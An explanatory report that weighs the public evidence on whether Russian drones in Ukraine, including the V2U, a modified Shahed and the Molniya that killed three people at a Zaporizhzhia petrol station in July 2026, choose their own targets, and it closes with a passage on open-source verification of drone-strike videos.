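The army that recovers a drone decides who may examine it and what the public learns. In Ukraine this is usually the army the drone was attacking, so most public evidence about autonomy in Russian drones comes from Ukrainian military intelligence. Other people can check its lists of parts, so those are good evidence. Its statements about how the drones choose targets are weaker because it often gives no software, logs or test results to support them.

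### The portal and the radio specialist

The agency publishes its analyses on the War & Sanctions website. Ukraine's anti-corruption agency and foreign ministry set up the site in 2022, according to Vincent's *AI-enabled Russian loitering munition built on NVIDIA, Sony & Intel components* (2025). Military intelligence relaunched it in June 2024, when it listed about 3,000 foreign components from Russian, Iranian and North Korean weapons, according to StateWatch's *Defence Intelligence of Ukraine relaunched the War and Sanctions website* (2024). By 2 March 2026, the site's counter had reached 5,534 components from 190 weapons, according to DroneXL (2026).

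Visitors can rotate a 3D model of a weapon and look up the maker and country of origin of each foreign part. The anti-corruption agency, NACP, has outside help examining the weapons. In *New components from Shaheds, Kalibr and Iskanders*, it thanks a state forensic institute, other research centres and the soldiers who seized the weapons.

The radio expert Beskrestnov, known as "Flash", publishes his own inspections, often sooner than the agency does. In May 2025 he posted about a new Russian drone, the V2U, weeks before the agency described it. His photographs of the modified Shahed appeared on 19 June, eight days before the Ukrainian press reported the agency's findings on a similar one.

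His posts give outsiders a second description to compare with the official one, but he isn't a neutral observer. He works closely with the Ukrainian military, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition*. Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, July 16, 2026* (2026) records that he also advised the defence ministry until 15 July 2026, when he announced that he would stop because the president had dismissed the minister. If he and the agency looked at the same wreck, their agreement would be evidence about only one drone.

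### The V2U

The V2U is a small, propeller-driven loitering munition launched from a catapult. The agency first noticed it at a military show in Kazan, Russia, in September 2024. Its first known use in combat was in Ukraine's Sumy region in February 2025. It is unclear which company developed it.

The agency published its analysis on 9 June 2025. The drone's computer was a Jetson Orin module plugged into a Chinese carrier board, which provides the module's power and connections. The examiners also found a Sony camera sensor, a 128-gigabyte storage drive, a single satellite-navigation module, a downward-pointing laser rangefinder, and a mobile modem with a Ukrainian SIM card. The warhead weighed 2.9 kilograms and combined a shaped charge with fragmentation and incendiary effects.

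Interfax-Ukraine's *Defense intelligence publishes data on new Russian strike UAV with AI* (2025) quotes much of the defense intelligence agency's statement. The table lists the statement's main claims alongside the evidence the agency gave for them.

| Claim about the V2U | How firmly the agency put it | Evidence it gave |
|---|---|---|
| A Jetson Orin is the main processor | As fact | The part itself |
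| An operator can fly it by video over a mobile network | As fact | The modem and SIM card |
| Russia has given up satellite navigation because of jamming | "Probably" | There is only one satellite module |
| It navigates by comparing the camera's view with stored photographs | "Presumably" | None beyond the parts |
| It searches for targets and selects them by itself | As fact | None |

The agency hedged its claim about navigation but not its most serious claim, which was about target selection. An examiner who had read the storage drive would have known whether it held photographs of the terrain, so the word "presumably" suggests that the agency had probably not read the drive or had chosen not to reveal what was on it. If it had not read the drive, its claim about target selection can't have come from software stored there. That claim may have come from another V2U, an intelligence source,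 or the Jetson's reputation.

The portal's entry for the V2U makes a weaker claim than the press statement. Vincent quotes it as describing a drone that recognises objects, with "automatic targeting possible". Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone*, which draws on the agency's data card, reports that the artificial intelligence recognises objects and can guide the drone to the target automatically. Both descriptions could fit a drone that has only terminal lock-on.

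News outlets then left out the remaining doubt. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s V2U drone uses AI for autonomous strikes in Ukraine’s Sumy Oblast* said the computer and processor let the drone engage targets "without human intervention", although a drone that waits for a person would have the same parts. Kohanets, in *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia’s AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone*, stated the presumed method of navigation as fact.

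Accounts also disagree about the carrier board. The agency's statement names a Leetop A203, while Long War Journal and the Ukrainian site Defense Express, which Tom's Hardware cites, name a Leetop A603. This may be a copying error, or there may have been two versions, since photographs suggest that the Russians changed the design over time. The discrepancy hardly affects what the drone could do, because the board carries a Jetson Orin in both accounts. But a clear photograph of the board's label, linked to a particular wreck, would settle it, and an investigator should expect such a photograph for every important part.

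The range figures don't agree either. The data card lists a cruising speed of 60 kilometres an hour and a flight time of up to an hour, which give a range of about 60 kilometres in still air. Beskrestnov has estimated 40 to 60 kilometres, which is consistent with the card, but has also estimated 80.

### Seven drones over a market

Beskrestnov went further than the agency, which did not address whether V2Us could work as a swarm. In May 2025 he reported that seven of them had formed a circle above the village of Velykyi Burluk, in the Kharkiv region, and then dived towards a cluster of vehicles and people at a market. In his account, the drones had noticed the vehicles and people and decided to attack. He thought that they recognised one another by colours painted on their wings.

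Seeing drones circle and dive, or finding paint on a wing, doesn't establish that the drones chose their own targets. Operators could have chosen the targets over the mobile network, or someone could have entered the location beforehand. The paint might only have helped the crews tell their aircraft apart. Long War Journal adds that even if the drones did select the vehicles themselves, the reason would be unclear. They may have failed to distinguish civilian from military vehicles, or their makers may have programmed them to attack civilian vehicles, which soldiers on both sides often use.

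Beskrestnov also reported 30 to 50 V2U flights a day and assumed that Russia was using them to train the software. Calibre Defence points out that this would work only if the Russians recovered the drones or got the information back some other way. A mobile link could have sent the video back, but an operator could have used the same link to choose targets. Calibre Defence also found it unclear what the V2U had been trained to attack, so an investigator can't compare that with what a drone hit.

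### A drone, a Shahed and a missile

Ukrainian soldiers had examined a better-preserved Russian drone in 2024. It was a small attack quadcopter that a pilot flies by video, and its makers had added an Orange Pi 5, a $120 to $150 hobby computer. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Military Analyze Russian Drone Equipped with MV Tech* describes a video in which the commander of the Birds of Magyar, a Ukrainian drone unit, takes the drone apart. Ukrainian jamming had brought it down in the Kherson region before it locked on to a target. It survived because the operator had forgotten to arm a device that would have blown it up when it fell.

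The commander said that the pilot brings the drone near the target and captures the target in the sight, and the drone then completes the attack itself. This is terminal lock-on. The way the drone was lost supports his account, because a drone that needs its pilot until lock-on is vulnerable to jamming until then. He had some reason to praise the technology, since he thought it offered a cheap solution to lost links. But he did not claim that the drone chose its own targets, as he could have if he had only wanted to frighten people.

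In late June 2025, the agency published its analysis of the Shahed variant called MS001, which Ukrainian forces had shot down over the Sumy region that month. The drone contained a Jetson Orin computer, an infrared camera, a radio modem, and equipment to send video or flight data or to control a group of drones. UNN's *The HUR showed the innards of the modernized Shahed-136 with a camera* reports that, according to the agency, the computer compares the camera's images with stored models for "re-aiming or target selection in automatic mode".

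The word "or" leaves it unclear whether a person chose the target. Re-aiming could mean correcting the dive towards a target that somebody had already picked, while automatic selection would make the attack an autonomous engagement. The agency also wrote that its examination was continuing. *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI* (Khrystoforov, 2025) describes a new ability to strike "predefined targets", a phrase that is no clearer, because someone could define either one particular building or a class of buildings in advance.

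Major General Vladyslav Klochkov called the MS001 "a digital predator" that selects the most valuable target and strikes "without external commands". But he also listed a radio modem among its main technologies. He thought the modem was for sending flight data and communicating within a swarm, while Beskrestnov, looking at a similar Shahed, had seen the modem as a means of manual control.

The agency was more careful by August 2026, when it announced that the S-71M Monokhrom cruise missile contained a Jetson Orin. It said only that the part "may indicate" the use of artificial intelligence, which is about as strong a claim as the part can support.

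The agency made other mistakes despite its caution. ArmyInform's *Nvidia Jetson Microcomputer Found in Russia’s New Monokhrom Missile* (2026), from a Ukrainian military news agency, attributes all 35 newly published components to the missile. Ukrainska Pravda reports that they came from several weapons and include a camera from a jet-powered Shahed and parts of the seeker from a Kinzhal ballistic missile. The second account is far more plausible, and anyone who read only ArmyInform's would have badly misjudged the missile's electronics.

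### Reasons to shade the truth

The portal's main purpose is to restrict supplies to Russia's arms industry, and the agency has called its database a "digital weapon". Militarnyi's *New Components and Foreign Parts Manufactured in 2025 Discovered in Shahed Drones* reports that officials pass the information to foreign governments so that those governments can adjust their sanctions. This gives the agency a reason to emphasise foreign parts, and an American chip in a drone that hunts people makes a stronger case for sanctions than the same chip in an autopilot. The agency has much less reason to invent parts, because a false accusation against a manufacturer could damage the whole campaign.

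Officers may also have domestic reasons to sound alarmed. Klochkov ended his post about the MS001 by complaining that Ukraine was "fighting inertia", and he criticised slow rounds of procurement and testing. An officer who wants his government to buy weapons faster has a reason to make the enemy's weapons sound as frightening as possible, even if he believes what he writes.

Secrecy, by contrast, leads armies to leave things out. If Ukraine's examiners published Russian recognition software, they might reveal what they had copied from it or how they planned to fool it. They might also draw attention to the similar drones Ukraine is developing. A missing log may therefore mean that the agency has no evidence or that it is withholding it.

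Russian claims about Ukrainian weapons should be treated the same way. Defence Blog's *Russia says Ukraine used new AGM-188 missiles in Voronezh strike* reports a Russian military Telegram channel's claim that Ukraine hit a semiconductor plant in Voronezh with the AGM-188, a new American-designed missile. Official sources had not confirmed it. Photographs of fragments with legible markings would make the claim much stronger, as they would for a Ukrainian one. Western firms also use Jetsons, including Helsing, whose drones Ukraine receives. If Russian examiners found a Jetson in a Ukrainian drone, that would prove no more about target selection than it did when Ukrainians found one in the V2U.

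Ukrainian reporting on Ukrainian drones can be just as imprecise. In September 2026 the news site Holovne v Ukraini ran a headline about drones that find and destroy targets by themselves. The article describes defence ministry trials of modules that automatically guide a drone through the last part of its flight to a moving target, which does not require the drone to find the target itself.

### Checking the work

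A party to a war can still produce sound evidence. Ukraine's examiners handle the actual weapons, often soon after an attack, which few outsiders can do. They also publish part names and markings, which are specific enough for manufacturers, rival analysts and the Russians to contradict, unlike a bare claim that a drone "thinks".

Other organisations have used some of these opportunities. Analysts at NAKO, a Ukrainian anti-corruption group, compared the portal's component data with data from other partners. In NAKO's *War&Sanctions* (2025), the researcher Marta Kharynovych recalls that the portal was sometimes more accurate or had a different photograph. Some of its information appeared nowhere else, so nobody could cross-check it that way. Like the portal, NAKO is Ukrainian, and letting foreign examiners such as Conflict Armament Research inspect wrecks is a stronger test, especially if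 they choose which ones.

The manufacturer can also confirm a part. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Responds After AI Chip Found Inside Russian Stealth Missile* reports that the chip in the S-71M was marked TE980M-A1, which corresponds to an Nvidia Jetson product. According to The Insider, the module's markings gave a production date of March 2025. The New York Times showed Nvidia photographs of hardware recovered from Russian drones while reporting on the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, and Nvidia confirmed that the photographs showed a Jetson Orin.

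Nvidia had little to gain from that answer, so it is good evidence of what the part was. But the company cannot tell from a photograph which wreck the part came from. It also says it can't track the modules once they are resold, and OODA Loop's *Ukraine says Nvidia Jetson gear found in Russian S-71M missile* quotes it as saying that used ones are available "through many reseller channels". The maker can therefore help identify the hardware, but it doesn't know what program a later buyer installed.

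A serious claim about target selection would come with raw data that a second laboratory could examine: a copy of the drone's storage and its hash, the list of target classes, the settings and any log. If publishing the data would help the enemy, the agency could show it to a few outside specialists, who could then report what they saw. The public statements on the V2U, the MS001 and the S-71M offered none of this.

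Readers can also check whether the examiners reported anything inconvenient. The agency disclosed that the V2U had a modem and could be flown by hand, and that the MS001 had a radio modem. These details weaken the case for autonomy, so disclosing them makes the agency's lists of parts more credible. It also helps to read the original wording where possible, because most of the certainty about the V2U's navigation, and much of the alarm about the MS001, came from people who retold the findings.

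### An accusation and an admission

A government's statement about its own weapons can be better evidence than its enemy's accusations. At the end of July 2026, Mykhailo Fedorov, whom Ukraine's president had dismissed as defence minister that month, told The New York Times that Ukraine had tested a drone in strikes on Russian-occupied Crimea (Kramer, 2026, *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*). The drone chooses its own targets and has no radio connection to a pilot. Fedorov said it was not yet in mass production.

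Officially, however, Ukraine does not field systems that can select and attack targets without human involvement, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). A government might argue that testing a weapon does not count as fielding it, but a test in a real strike can still kill people. The article also reports that Ukraine prohibits artificial intelligence in the final stage of an interception. That is hard to reconcile with the ministry's trials of terminal guidance, unless the ban covers something narrower.

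An invented example shows why the source of a statement matters. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that an army has a drone that can choose its own targets. The army's enemy would probably accuse it of having one either way, say with a 90 per cent chance if it did and a 60 per cent chance if it did not, so an accusation should raise the investigator's estimate only to 27 per cent. The army's own minister would rarely admit to having one, say with a 20 per cent chance if it did and a 1 per cent chance if it did not, so an admission should raise the estimate from 20 to 83 per cent.

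Fedorov's statement deserves less weight than that. He has long championed robotic weapons, and he told the newspaper that if he moved to the private sector, he would choose a company working on a promising technology, giving this drone as one example. He therefore had a reason to make it sound impressive. If such a minister would exaggerate in 5 per cent of the cases where the claim is false, instead of 1 per cent, the same calculation gives only 50 per cent. Kramer also paraphrased the claim rather than quoting it, so Fedorov's exact words might have been more limited. Still, he had just run the ministry and was in a position to know.

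Another Ukrainian admission came from Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, the head of the drone manufacturer Aero Center, who described a single test near the town of Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024. Ten drones flew to the front, cut their links and entered a "Terminator" mode, in which they were to attack any target within a set area. InternetUA (2026) reports that piloted drones later found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers there, and that the company concluded from this that the autonomous drones had killed them. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test.

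Kokhanovskyy gave more detail than Fedorov, but he sells drones, and his account of the deaths depends on an inference. Chasiv Yar was a heavily contested town where soldiers also died from artillery and piloted drones. Video showing the same soldiers alive before the test would have made his conclusion much stronger. It would still not show that the software had picked them out, since a drone might have dived at a vehicle or debris nearby.

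Neither man's statement establishes what happened in a particular attack, but investigators could ask Fedorov which unit made the Crimean strikes and on what dates, and could ask Kokhanovskyy for the ten drones' mission files and the inspection video. An investigator with only the wreck of a Russian V2U has nobody comparable to ask.

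## Did a machine choose the target in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026?

The Ukrainian officials who investigated a fatal strike on Zaporizhzhia say they had software from a drone's computer, which the public analyses of the V2U lacked. By their account, people chose a petrol station and left the drone to choose what to hit there. The published evidence makes it very unlikely that a pilot was steering. It makes autonomous selection plausible but does not prove it, partly because the drone hit a wall before it reached whatever it was aiming for.

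### The strike

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, crashed into a wall and exploded. The Insider names the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. That evening Ivan Fedorov, the head of the regional military administration (not the former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov), announced two deaths and nine injuries. According to RBC-Ukraine, he said a kamikaze drone had hit the station's grounds and damaged cars there. The report of his statement contains nothing about artificial intelligence.

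Early accounts differ on the time of the attack. The emergency service put it in the morning, according to Holovne v Ukraini, while Pryamyi's *In Zaporizhia, a Russian drone attacked a gas station* put it in the afternoon. At 9:57 that morning, 24 Kanal had already reported a drone strike on a petrol station in the city, with three people injured, but that may have been a different attack. An investigator would need to establish the time because part of the Ukrainian case is that the drones sent no radio signals, and a detector's records are useful only if they cover the minutes when the drones were in flight.

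The New York Times published its investigation seven weeks later, on 24 August. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, cites Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined wreckage from this and other strikes. They said that people had programmed the drone to fly to this particular station, and that it chose its exact target, "most likely propane tanks", by itself once it was close.

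### The evidence, item by item

The drone was a Molniya, a cheap plywood aircraft that normally needs an operator and a radio link. *NYT* (2026), a summary by the Russian news site Meduza, gives Ukrainian investigators' reasons for thinking that this drone and others like it had flown without an operator. The table compares each piece of evidence with the six findings.

| Evidence | Which drone it came from | Findings it bears on | What it leaves open |
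|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras but no control antennas | The fatal drone and others, according to officials | Capability; mode in use | The drone may have flown to fixed coordinates |
| No radio signals | A group of about six, including the fatal drone | Mode in use | The same, and how well the detectors covered the area |
| Nvidia Jetson Orin computers | Reporters photographed two, both in other drones | Capability | The computer may only have navigated |
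| Stored terrain images | An unencrypted module, "in the Zaporizhzhia attack" | Installed software | They are for navigation, whoever chose the target |
| Code showing target types, such as propane tanks | Apparently the same module | Capability; installed software | Whether the software picked a target on this flight |
| A similar wreck with a camera and computer but no antenna | A Molniya found before 6 July | Capability of this version | What happened on 6 July |

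Nothing in the table directly records who or what selected the target. Nor does any of it identify the crew or their orders.

### Why a pilot is unlikely

A pilot who steers a drone by video needs it to send pictures back. Ordinary Molniyas do this with powerful transmitters of 5 to 10 watts, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia's cheap Molniya drones fly too low for radar*. If half a dozen of them approached a city without any detectable signal, they were probably not sending video by radio.

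Detectors can miss a transmission on an unfamiliar frequency, or one that a directional antenna sends away from them. A drone using the mobile network could also be hard to pick out among thousands of phones. But the examiners also found no antennas. A blast can destroy an antenna, though some of the drones did not explode, including the two that officials showed to reporters. If a pilot was controlling the drones by radio, the detectors must have missed the signal and the examiners must have missed the antenna, on several aircraft.

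A fibre-optic cable would also explain the silence. Euromaidan Press' *Russia's AI drone can't be jammed or detected* (2026), published three days after the strike, reports that Russia was already testing a Molniya with one. But this explanation is weak because an intact drone would still contain the spool, or at least its mounting, and examiners would almost certainly notice it.

A Molniya without an antenna had earlier struck a Ukrainian facility, so Russia already had such a version. Levytska (2026), in *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia*, reports that by 3 July the radio expert Serhii Beskrestnov was warning that Russia had begun using this version "en masse" in the city. He published a photograph and wrote that drone detectors would no longer protect people. A drone of this kind over Zaporizhzhia on 6 July was therefore not unusual.

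In a comment on the earlier wreck quoted by TechRadar, Beskrestnov predicted that navigation, target acquisition and attack "will become fully autonomous". Ukrainian commanders therefore already had this explanation in mind when they examined the July wreckage. Kramer reports that they first suspected the drones were autonomous because they had Nvidia modules and no antennas, and that further investigation confirmed it. The additional evidence seems to have been the contents of the module.

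In May 2026, before the strike, Russia's defence ministry stated that the Molniya-2's software could use machine vision to track and pursue targets, according to www1.ru's *The internal components of the "Molniya-2" drones* (2026). This description falls short of autonomous target selection. The ministry presented the software as a way to help crews work despite jamming, which sounds like terminal lock-on. Given its timing, the statement is not a reply to the Ukrainian account, but in it the ministry admitted that some Molniyas carry vision software that can steer them at a target. If a drone had no link, however, an operator could not have marked the target during the flight.

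### Coordinates or a choice by the software

With a pilot largely ruled out, the main rival explanation is that the drone navigated by camera to a fixed point. That would account for the missing antenna, the radio silence, the Jetson and the terrain images. It would also account for the group flight, since a crew can load the same route into six drones.

The code is the only evidence that clearly favours the view that the software chose the target. Officials told The New York Times that the code showed which types of target the drone had been trained to recognise and attack. A drone that only flies to coordinates does not need a network trained to spot propane tanks, although its makers might install the same software on every aircraft.

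A list of target types would not normally show which mode was in use, because the software might have to wait for an operator to confirm a target. The missing antenna reduces that uncertainty, because a drone with no receiver cannot get a confirmation and nobody would sensibly set it to wait for one. If one drone had both no link and working code that steered it towards any tank it recognised, its makers almost certainly meant it to choose its own targets. The crew could still have turned that function off for a particular flight.

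This argument depends on the code doing what the officials described. To say that a drone will attack tanks, an examiner has to trace the program from recognizing a tank to the commands that move the control surfaces. Kramer's description, "recognize and attack", suggests that the examiners did this, but he does not explain how. The officials' account, as Kramer and Meduza report it, includes no flight log or record of the settings.

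The word "trained" also bears on whether a person chose the target. dev.ua's *Autonomous Russian AI drone with NVIDIA chip killed three civilians in Zaporizhia* describes the code as containing "target templates". If a template was a picture of the tanks at this one station, a person had already picked those tanks and the software only had to find them. A network trained on thousands of pictures of tanks would have left the choice among tanks to the drone. Kramer writes of types of target, which better fits a trained network, and dev.ua was summarising the same investigation. Anyone with a copy of the files could check within minutes which kind of software it was.

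### Whose computer did they read?

Kramer writes that, according to officials, the chip "in the Zaporizhzhia attack" was not encrypted, so they could see the terrain images on it. In the next sentence, Kramer writes that they could also examine the code. The natural reading is that the images and the code came from the drone that killed three people. Meduza read it that way, referring to the computer in the drone that struck the city.

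There are reasons to doubt this reading. The fatal drone exploded, while at least two others came down nearly whole and would have been much easier to examine. Reporters photographed the modules in those two, and Meduza points out that the wreckage of the fatal drone does not appear in the article. According to The Insider's summary, the Jetsons came from the wreckage of "other" Russian drones. "The Zaporizhzhia attack" could also refer to the whole group of about six drones.

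Officials said that the fatal drone's operators had programmed it to go to one particular station, which suggests that the officials may have recovered data from the drone. They could have learned its destination from a mission file in its memory, or from terrain images that ended at the station. But they could also have inferred it from where the drone crashed, without any data from the drone itself.

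The public account does not show which device the code came from. The module's serial number, with a record of when and where it was recovered, would show this. Until then, the code is good evidence about drones Russia was using in Zaporizhzhia that summer, but weaker evidence about the one that hit the wall.

As an invented example, suppose an investigator has ruled out a pilot and thinks it equally likely that the drone was sent to a fixed point or that its software selected the target. Suppose also that 90 per cent of drones that select their own targets carry such code, but only 10 per cent of fixed-point drones do. If the code came from the fatal drone, the chance that the drone was flying in a self-selecting mode rises from 50 to 90 per cent.

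If the code came from another drone, it is weaker evidence, because that drone might carry the code even if the fatal one had simpler software. Suppose the investigator would expect to find the code in the other drone 80 per cent of the time if the fatal drone could select its target, and 40 per cent of the time if it could not. The chance that the fatal drone could select its target then rises only from 50 to 67 per cent.

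Examiners are also lucky to have any module to read. The AI-equipped Molniya that Ukrainian forces shot down over the city in early July had a separate circuit designed to blow it up when someone opened the top cover, according to Euromaidan Press. Its makers may have thought the circuit made encryption unnecessary.

### A wall is not a propane tank

According to The Insider, the drone failed to get around a building near the station. The crash therefore neither supports nor contradicts the phrase "most likely propane tanks," which is an inference from the code and from what stood at the station. If the drone had flown past the pumps and a shop and hit a tank, the point of impact would have supported the officials' account.

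The drone may not have selected a target by then. If the building stood between the camera and the tanks, the software could not have detected them, and the drone was probably still navigating towards the station. Or it may have detected a tank over the roof or past a corner, steered straight for it and clipped the wall. A drone diving on fixed coordinates that could not sense obstacles could have hit the same wall. A pilot watching the video would have been more likely to avoid the wall, but could still have hit it.

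The building's location, the direction of flight and the view from the last few hundred metres would narrow the possibilities. An examiner could also run the recovered software on pictures taken along the same approach. If the software never recognised a tank before the wall blocked the view, it would be hard to argue that the drone selected the target itself on this flight, even if it was capable of doing so.

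Other strikes might provide a better test. Ukraine says Russia has been testing autonomous drones in the city since May. UNN's *Two people killed and three injured in an airstrike in Zaporizhzhia region* (2026) reports that on 7 June a drone hit another Zaporizhzhia petrol station and liquefied gas tanks caught fire. UNN also reported that a drone strike on a station there on 9 July killed one person and injured three. Neither report identifies the type of drone. A blast elsewhere on the site may have ignited the tanks in June, and a human pilot would have had as much reason as a machine to aim at them.

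Investigators could, however, map every impact by a Molniya that had no antenna. If the drones repeatedly hit tanks, even though the tanks stood in a different place at each station, fixed coordinates for the middle of the site would not explain the hits. Fixed coordinates for the tanks still could, so the most useful strikes to examine would be those at stations where somebody had moved a tank after the latest satellite photograph.

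The choice of petrol stations is not a sign of autonomy. A photograph in NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026) shows that Russian drones also hit one in the Dnipropetrovsk region on 1 July, and DSnews reported that they hit others in Kharkiv two days later. Local air defence officials told The New York Times that the tests in Zaporizhzhia had targeted military recruitment centres and the pumps or tanks at petrol stations, but it was not clear why Russia had picked these.

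### What people decided

Even if the officials are right about everything, people made most of the decisions. They decided to attack petrol stations, picked this one, trained the software to look for propane tanks, and launched a drone that nobody could call back. The software only had to choose an object at the station.

Whether the software chose the target depends on what the target was. A crew that fires a missile at a warship may let the missile select which part of the hull to hit, but few people would say that the missile chose the target. If the target was the petrol station, a person chose it and the software chose only an aim point, so this was not an autonomous engagement. If each tank, pump and parked car counts as a separate target, the software had several targets to choose from.

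The definitions of an autonomous weapon give different answers here, as they did for the column of trucks. The tanks at one named station seem to be the kind of "specific group of targets" that the Geneva text excludes, but under a literal reading of the Red Cross definition, the drone would have selected the target.

It would help to know what the drone was set to do if it found no tank. It might have dived on the station's coordinates anyway, in which case the software only refined a human choice. Or it might have flown on and attacked the first tank it detected, perhaps one behind a house. Any limits on the search would be in its mission file.

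No official is reported to have said that the software picked out the three people who died. By the officials' account, it was looking for tanks, and the victims were near the place where the drone crashed. In this case a human made the decision that brought an armed drone to a petrol station, although Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, told The New York Times that "machines are making decisions to strike". That may be a fair description of the tests as a whole.

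It is not known who made that decision. Euromaidan Press reports that preliminary Ukrainian assessments identify Russia's 50th Varyag Unmanned Systems Brigade as the main operator of the AI-equipped Molniya, alongside a unit called Rubicon. These assessments cover who operates that version of the drone in general, not who launched this one. The standard Molniya's declared range of 40 kilometres limits where the crew could have been, but does not identify the crew or its orders.

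### What the experts and the UN made of it

Kateryna Bondar, who studies military AI at the Washington think tank CSIS, told The New York Times that this would be the first documented case in which a Russian drone fitted with such a system had killed civilians. Her claim is about what the drone carried, and it doesn't cover Ukrainian drones or the killing of soldiers. It also excludes attacks without confirmed deaths, such as the one Beskrestnov described in which drones dived at a crowd in a market.

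Bondar also called the Nvidia module "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. The module has other uses, so the code would be much better proof. In *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026), she had drawn a similar conclusion about the V2U from missing communication parts, a capable computer and the drones' behaviour. That conclusion has to depend mostly on the behaviour.

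Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, described the drone that killed the three civilians as "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". His description is compatible with the officials' account but emphasizes more what people had prepared, and "track" is a weaker word than "choose". Training in virtual reality probably means that the developers used computer-generated scenes. An examiner would have to find out whether those scenes resembled a Ukrainian petrol station closely enough for the software to work at a real one.

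Nvidia confirmed that the photographs showed a Jetson Orin, which it described as a consumer-grade product "sold to students, developers and startups". Its confirmation applies only to the two drones that reporters saw. Ukrainian officials are the only public source for the claims about the fatal drone and the code.

This is still much stronger evidence than the UN panel offered for the Kargu-2 in Libya. Investigators of the Zaporizhzhia attack have a date, named victims, wreckage, hardware that its maker confirmed, and software that someone says they have read and could show to others. The panel offered only a sentence about how the weapons "were programmed", without a traceable source or a link to a particular attack.

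Some retellings went beyond the investigation's findings. OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), a machine-written database entry, states that the drone "independently selected and struck a gas station". But selecting the target was the one choice that the officials attributed to people, and in Kramer's account the drone was still trying to reach the station. The entry also calls the case one of the first "confirmed" ones.

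UN officials were more careful. On 24 August, the day the investigation appeared, the UN secretary-general and the president of the Red Cross warned that the world was "dangerously close" to a future in which autonomous weapons could target humans, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *World must rein in autonomous weapons*. A summary from the UN's Geneva newsroom, listed beside UNOG's *UN High Commissioner for Human Rights Volker Türk’s Global Update*, introduced their appeal by referring to "unconfirmed reports" that such drones were in use.

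Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, told the Human Rights Council on 7 September that he was "horrified" by the reports. Global Issues' *AI* (2026), which reprints the UN's news story, says Russia "allegedly" deployed the drones and that Ukraine had reportedly tested such weapons too. It wrongly dates the deaths to August, which is when the newspaper reported them. Türk called for an urgent ban on weapons that can kill "without human involvement". Read literally, that phrase might not cover a drone whose operators had chosen the petrol station.

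## What can video, public records and witnesses add?

In Zaporizhzhia, investigators had to work out from wreckage and the absence of radio signals whether anyone had been steering the drone. In and around Kherson, a city on the Dnipro river in southern Ukraine, they could often watch footage from the drone's own camera, because Telegram channels close to Russian drone units posted it. Human Rights Watch's *Hunted From Above* (2025) and the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine's *They are hunting us* (2025) combine those posts with interviews. Together they make a strong case that people watched individual civilians on a screen and chose to attack them, rather than leaving the choice of target to the drone.

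### From a post to usable evidence

The main guide to this kind of work is the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), from the UN human rights office (OHCHR) and the Human Rights Center at UC Berkeley. It divides an open-source investigation into six steps: searching online, making a first assessment of the results, collecting material, preserving it, verifying it and analysing it. It sets out principles and does not recommend particular software, which would soon be out of date.

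Investigators need to save online material quickly because posts disappear and accounts change. In March 2025 a channel called Habr, which claimed to belong to a Russian drone operator, renamed itself Sueta, and a second channel appeared under the old username. Anyone who had noted only the username would have ended up at the wrong channel. Investigators therefore save the video file, caption and account details, record when they saved them, and compute a hash of the file, as they would for a copied memory chip. The protocol also advises them to log what each user does with the material, and to disguise their internet connection so that the people under investigation don't notice them. Prosecutors must usually establish a video's authenticity and chain of custody to use it in court.

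Human Rights Watch compared landmarks in a video with satellite images and street-level photographs to find where it was filmed, and used shadows to help estimate the time of day. In Kherson in early September, shadows point due north at about 12:50 p.m. and move roughly 24 degrees an hour around that time, so a 6-degree measurement error shifts the estimate by about 15 minutes. Shadows can't establish the date, because the sun follows almost the same path in April. Researchers also ran reverse image searches to check that a video had not appeared online before the date of the post. These searches detect reused footage, but not an old recording that nobody had published.

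A video posted on 2 September 2024 shows how footage, local reports and witness testimony can be combined. A drone follows a silver car for about 200 metres through Antonivka, a suburb of Kherson, and drops a munition on its windscreen. Shadows in the video indicated that it was about 1 p.m. Local authorities and media reported that a drone had killed a retired doctor at about that time as he drove home with his wife. The UN commission interviewed a woman who had lost her husband and an eye in an Antonivka attack shown in a video posted the same day. This was almost certainly the same attack.

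If several cameras film one explosion, investigators can line up the recordings by the flash. The bang is less reliable, since sound takes about three seconds to travel a kilometre.

Human Rights Watch calls a video "verified" only if it has confirmed the place, timeframe and context. "Analyzed" means that it has confirmed some of these, and "reviewed" means that the video has not gone through several checks. None of the labels covers who or what chose the target, so an investigator has to work that out separately.

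### The Kherson investigations

In October 2025, the commission, which the UN Human Rights Council set up in 2022, extended its work along the river in a second report, Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine (2025). The table compares the three inquiries, but the October figures also cover an investigation into deportations.

| | Human Rights Watch, June 2025 | Commission, May 2025 | Commission, October 2025 |
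|---|---|---|---|
| People interviewed | 59, including 36 survivors and witnesses | 91 | 226 |
| Public videos | 83 from Telegram, and a few from other platforms | Over 300, of which it located 124 | Over 500, of which it located 247 |
| Area of the drone attacks | Two districts of Kherson | Over 100 km of riverside | Over 300 km of riverside |

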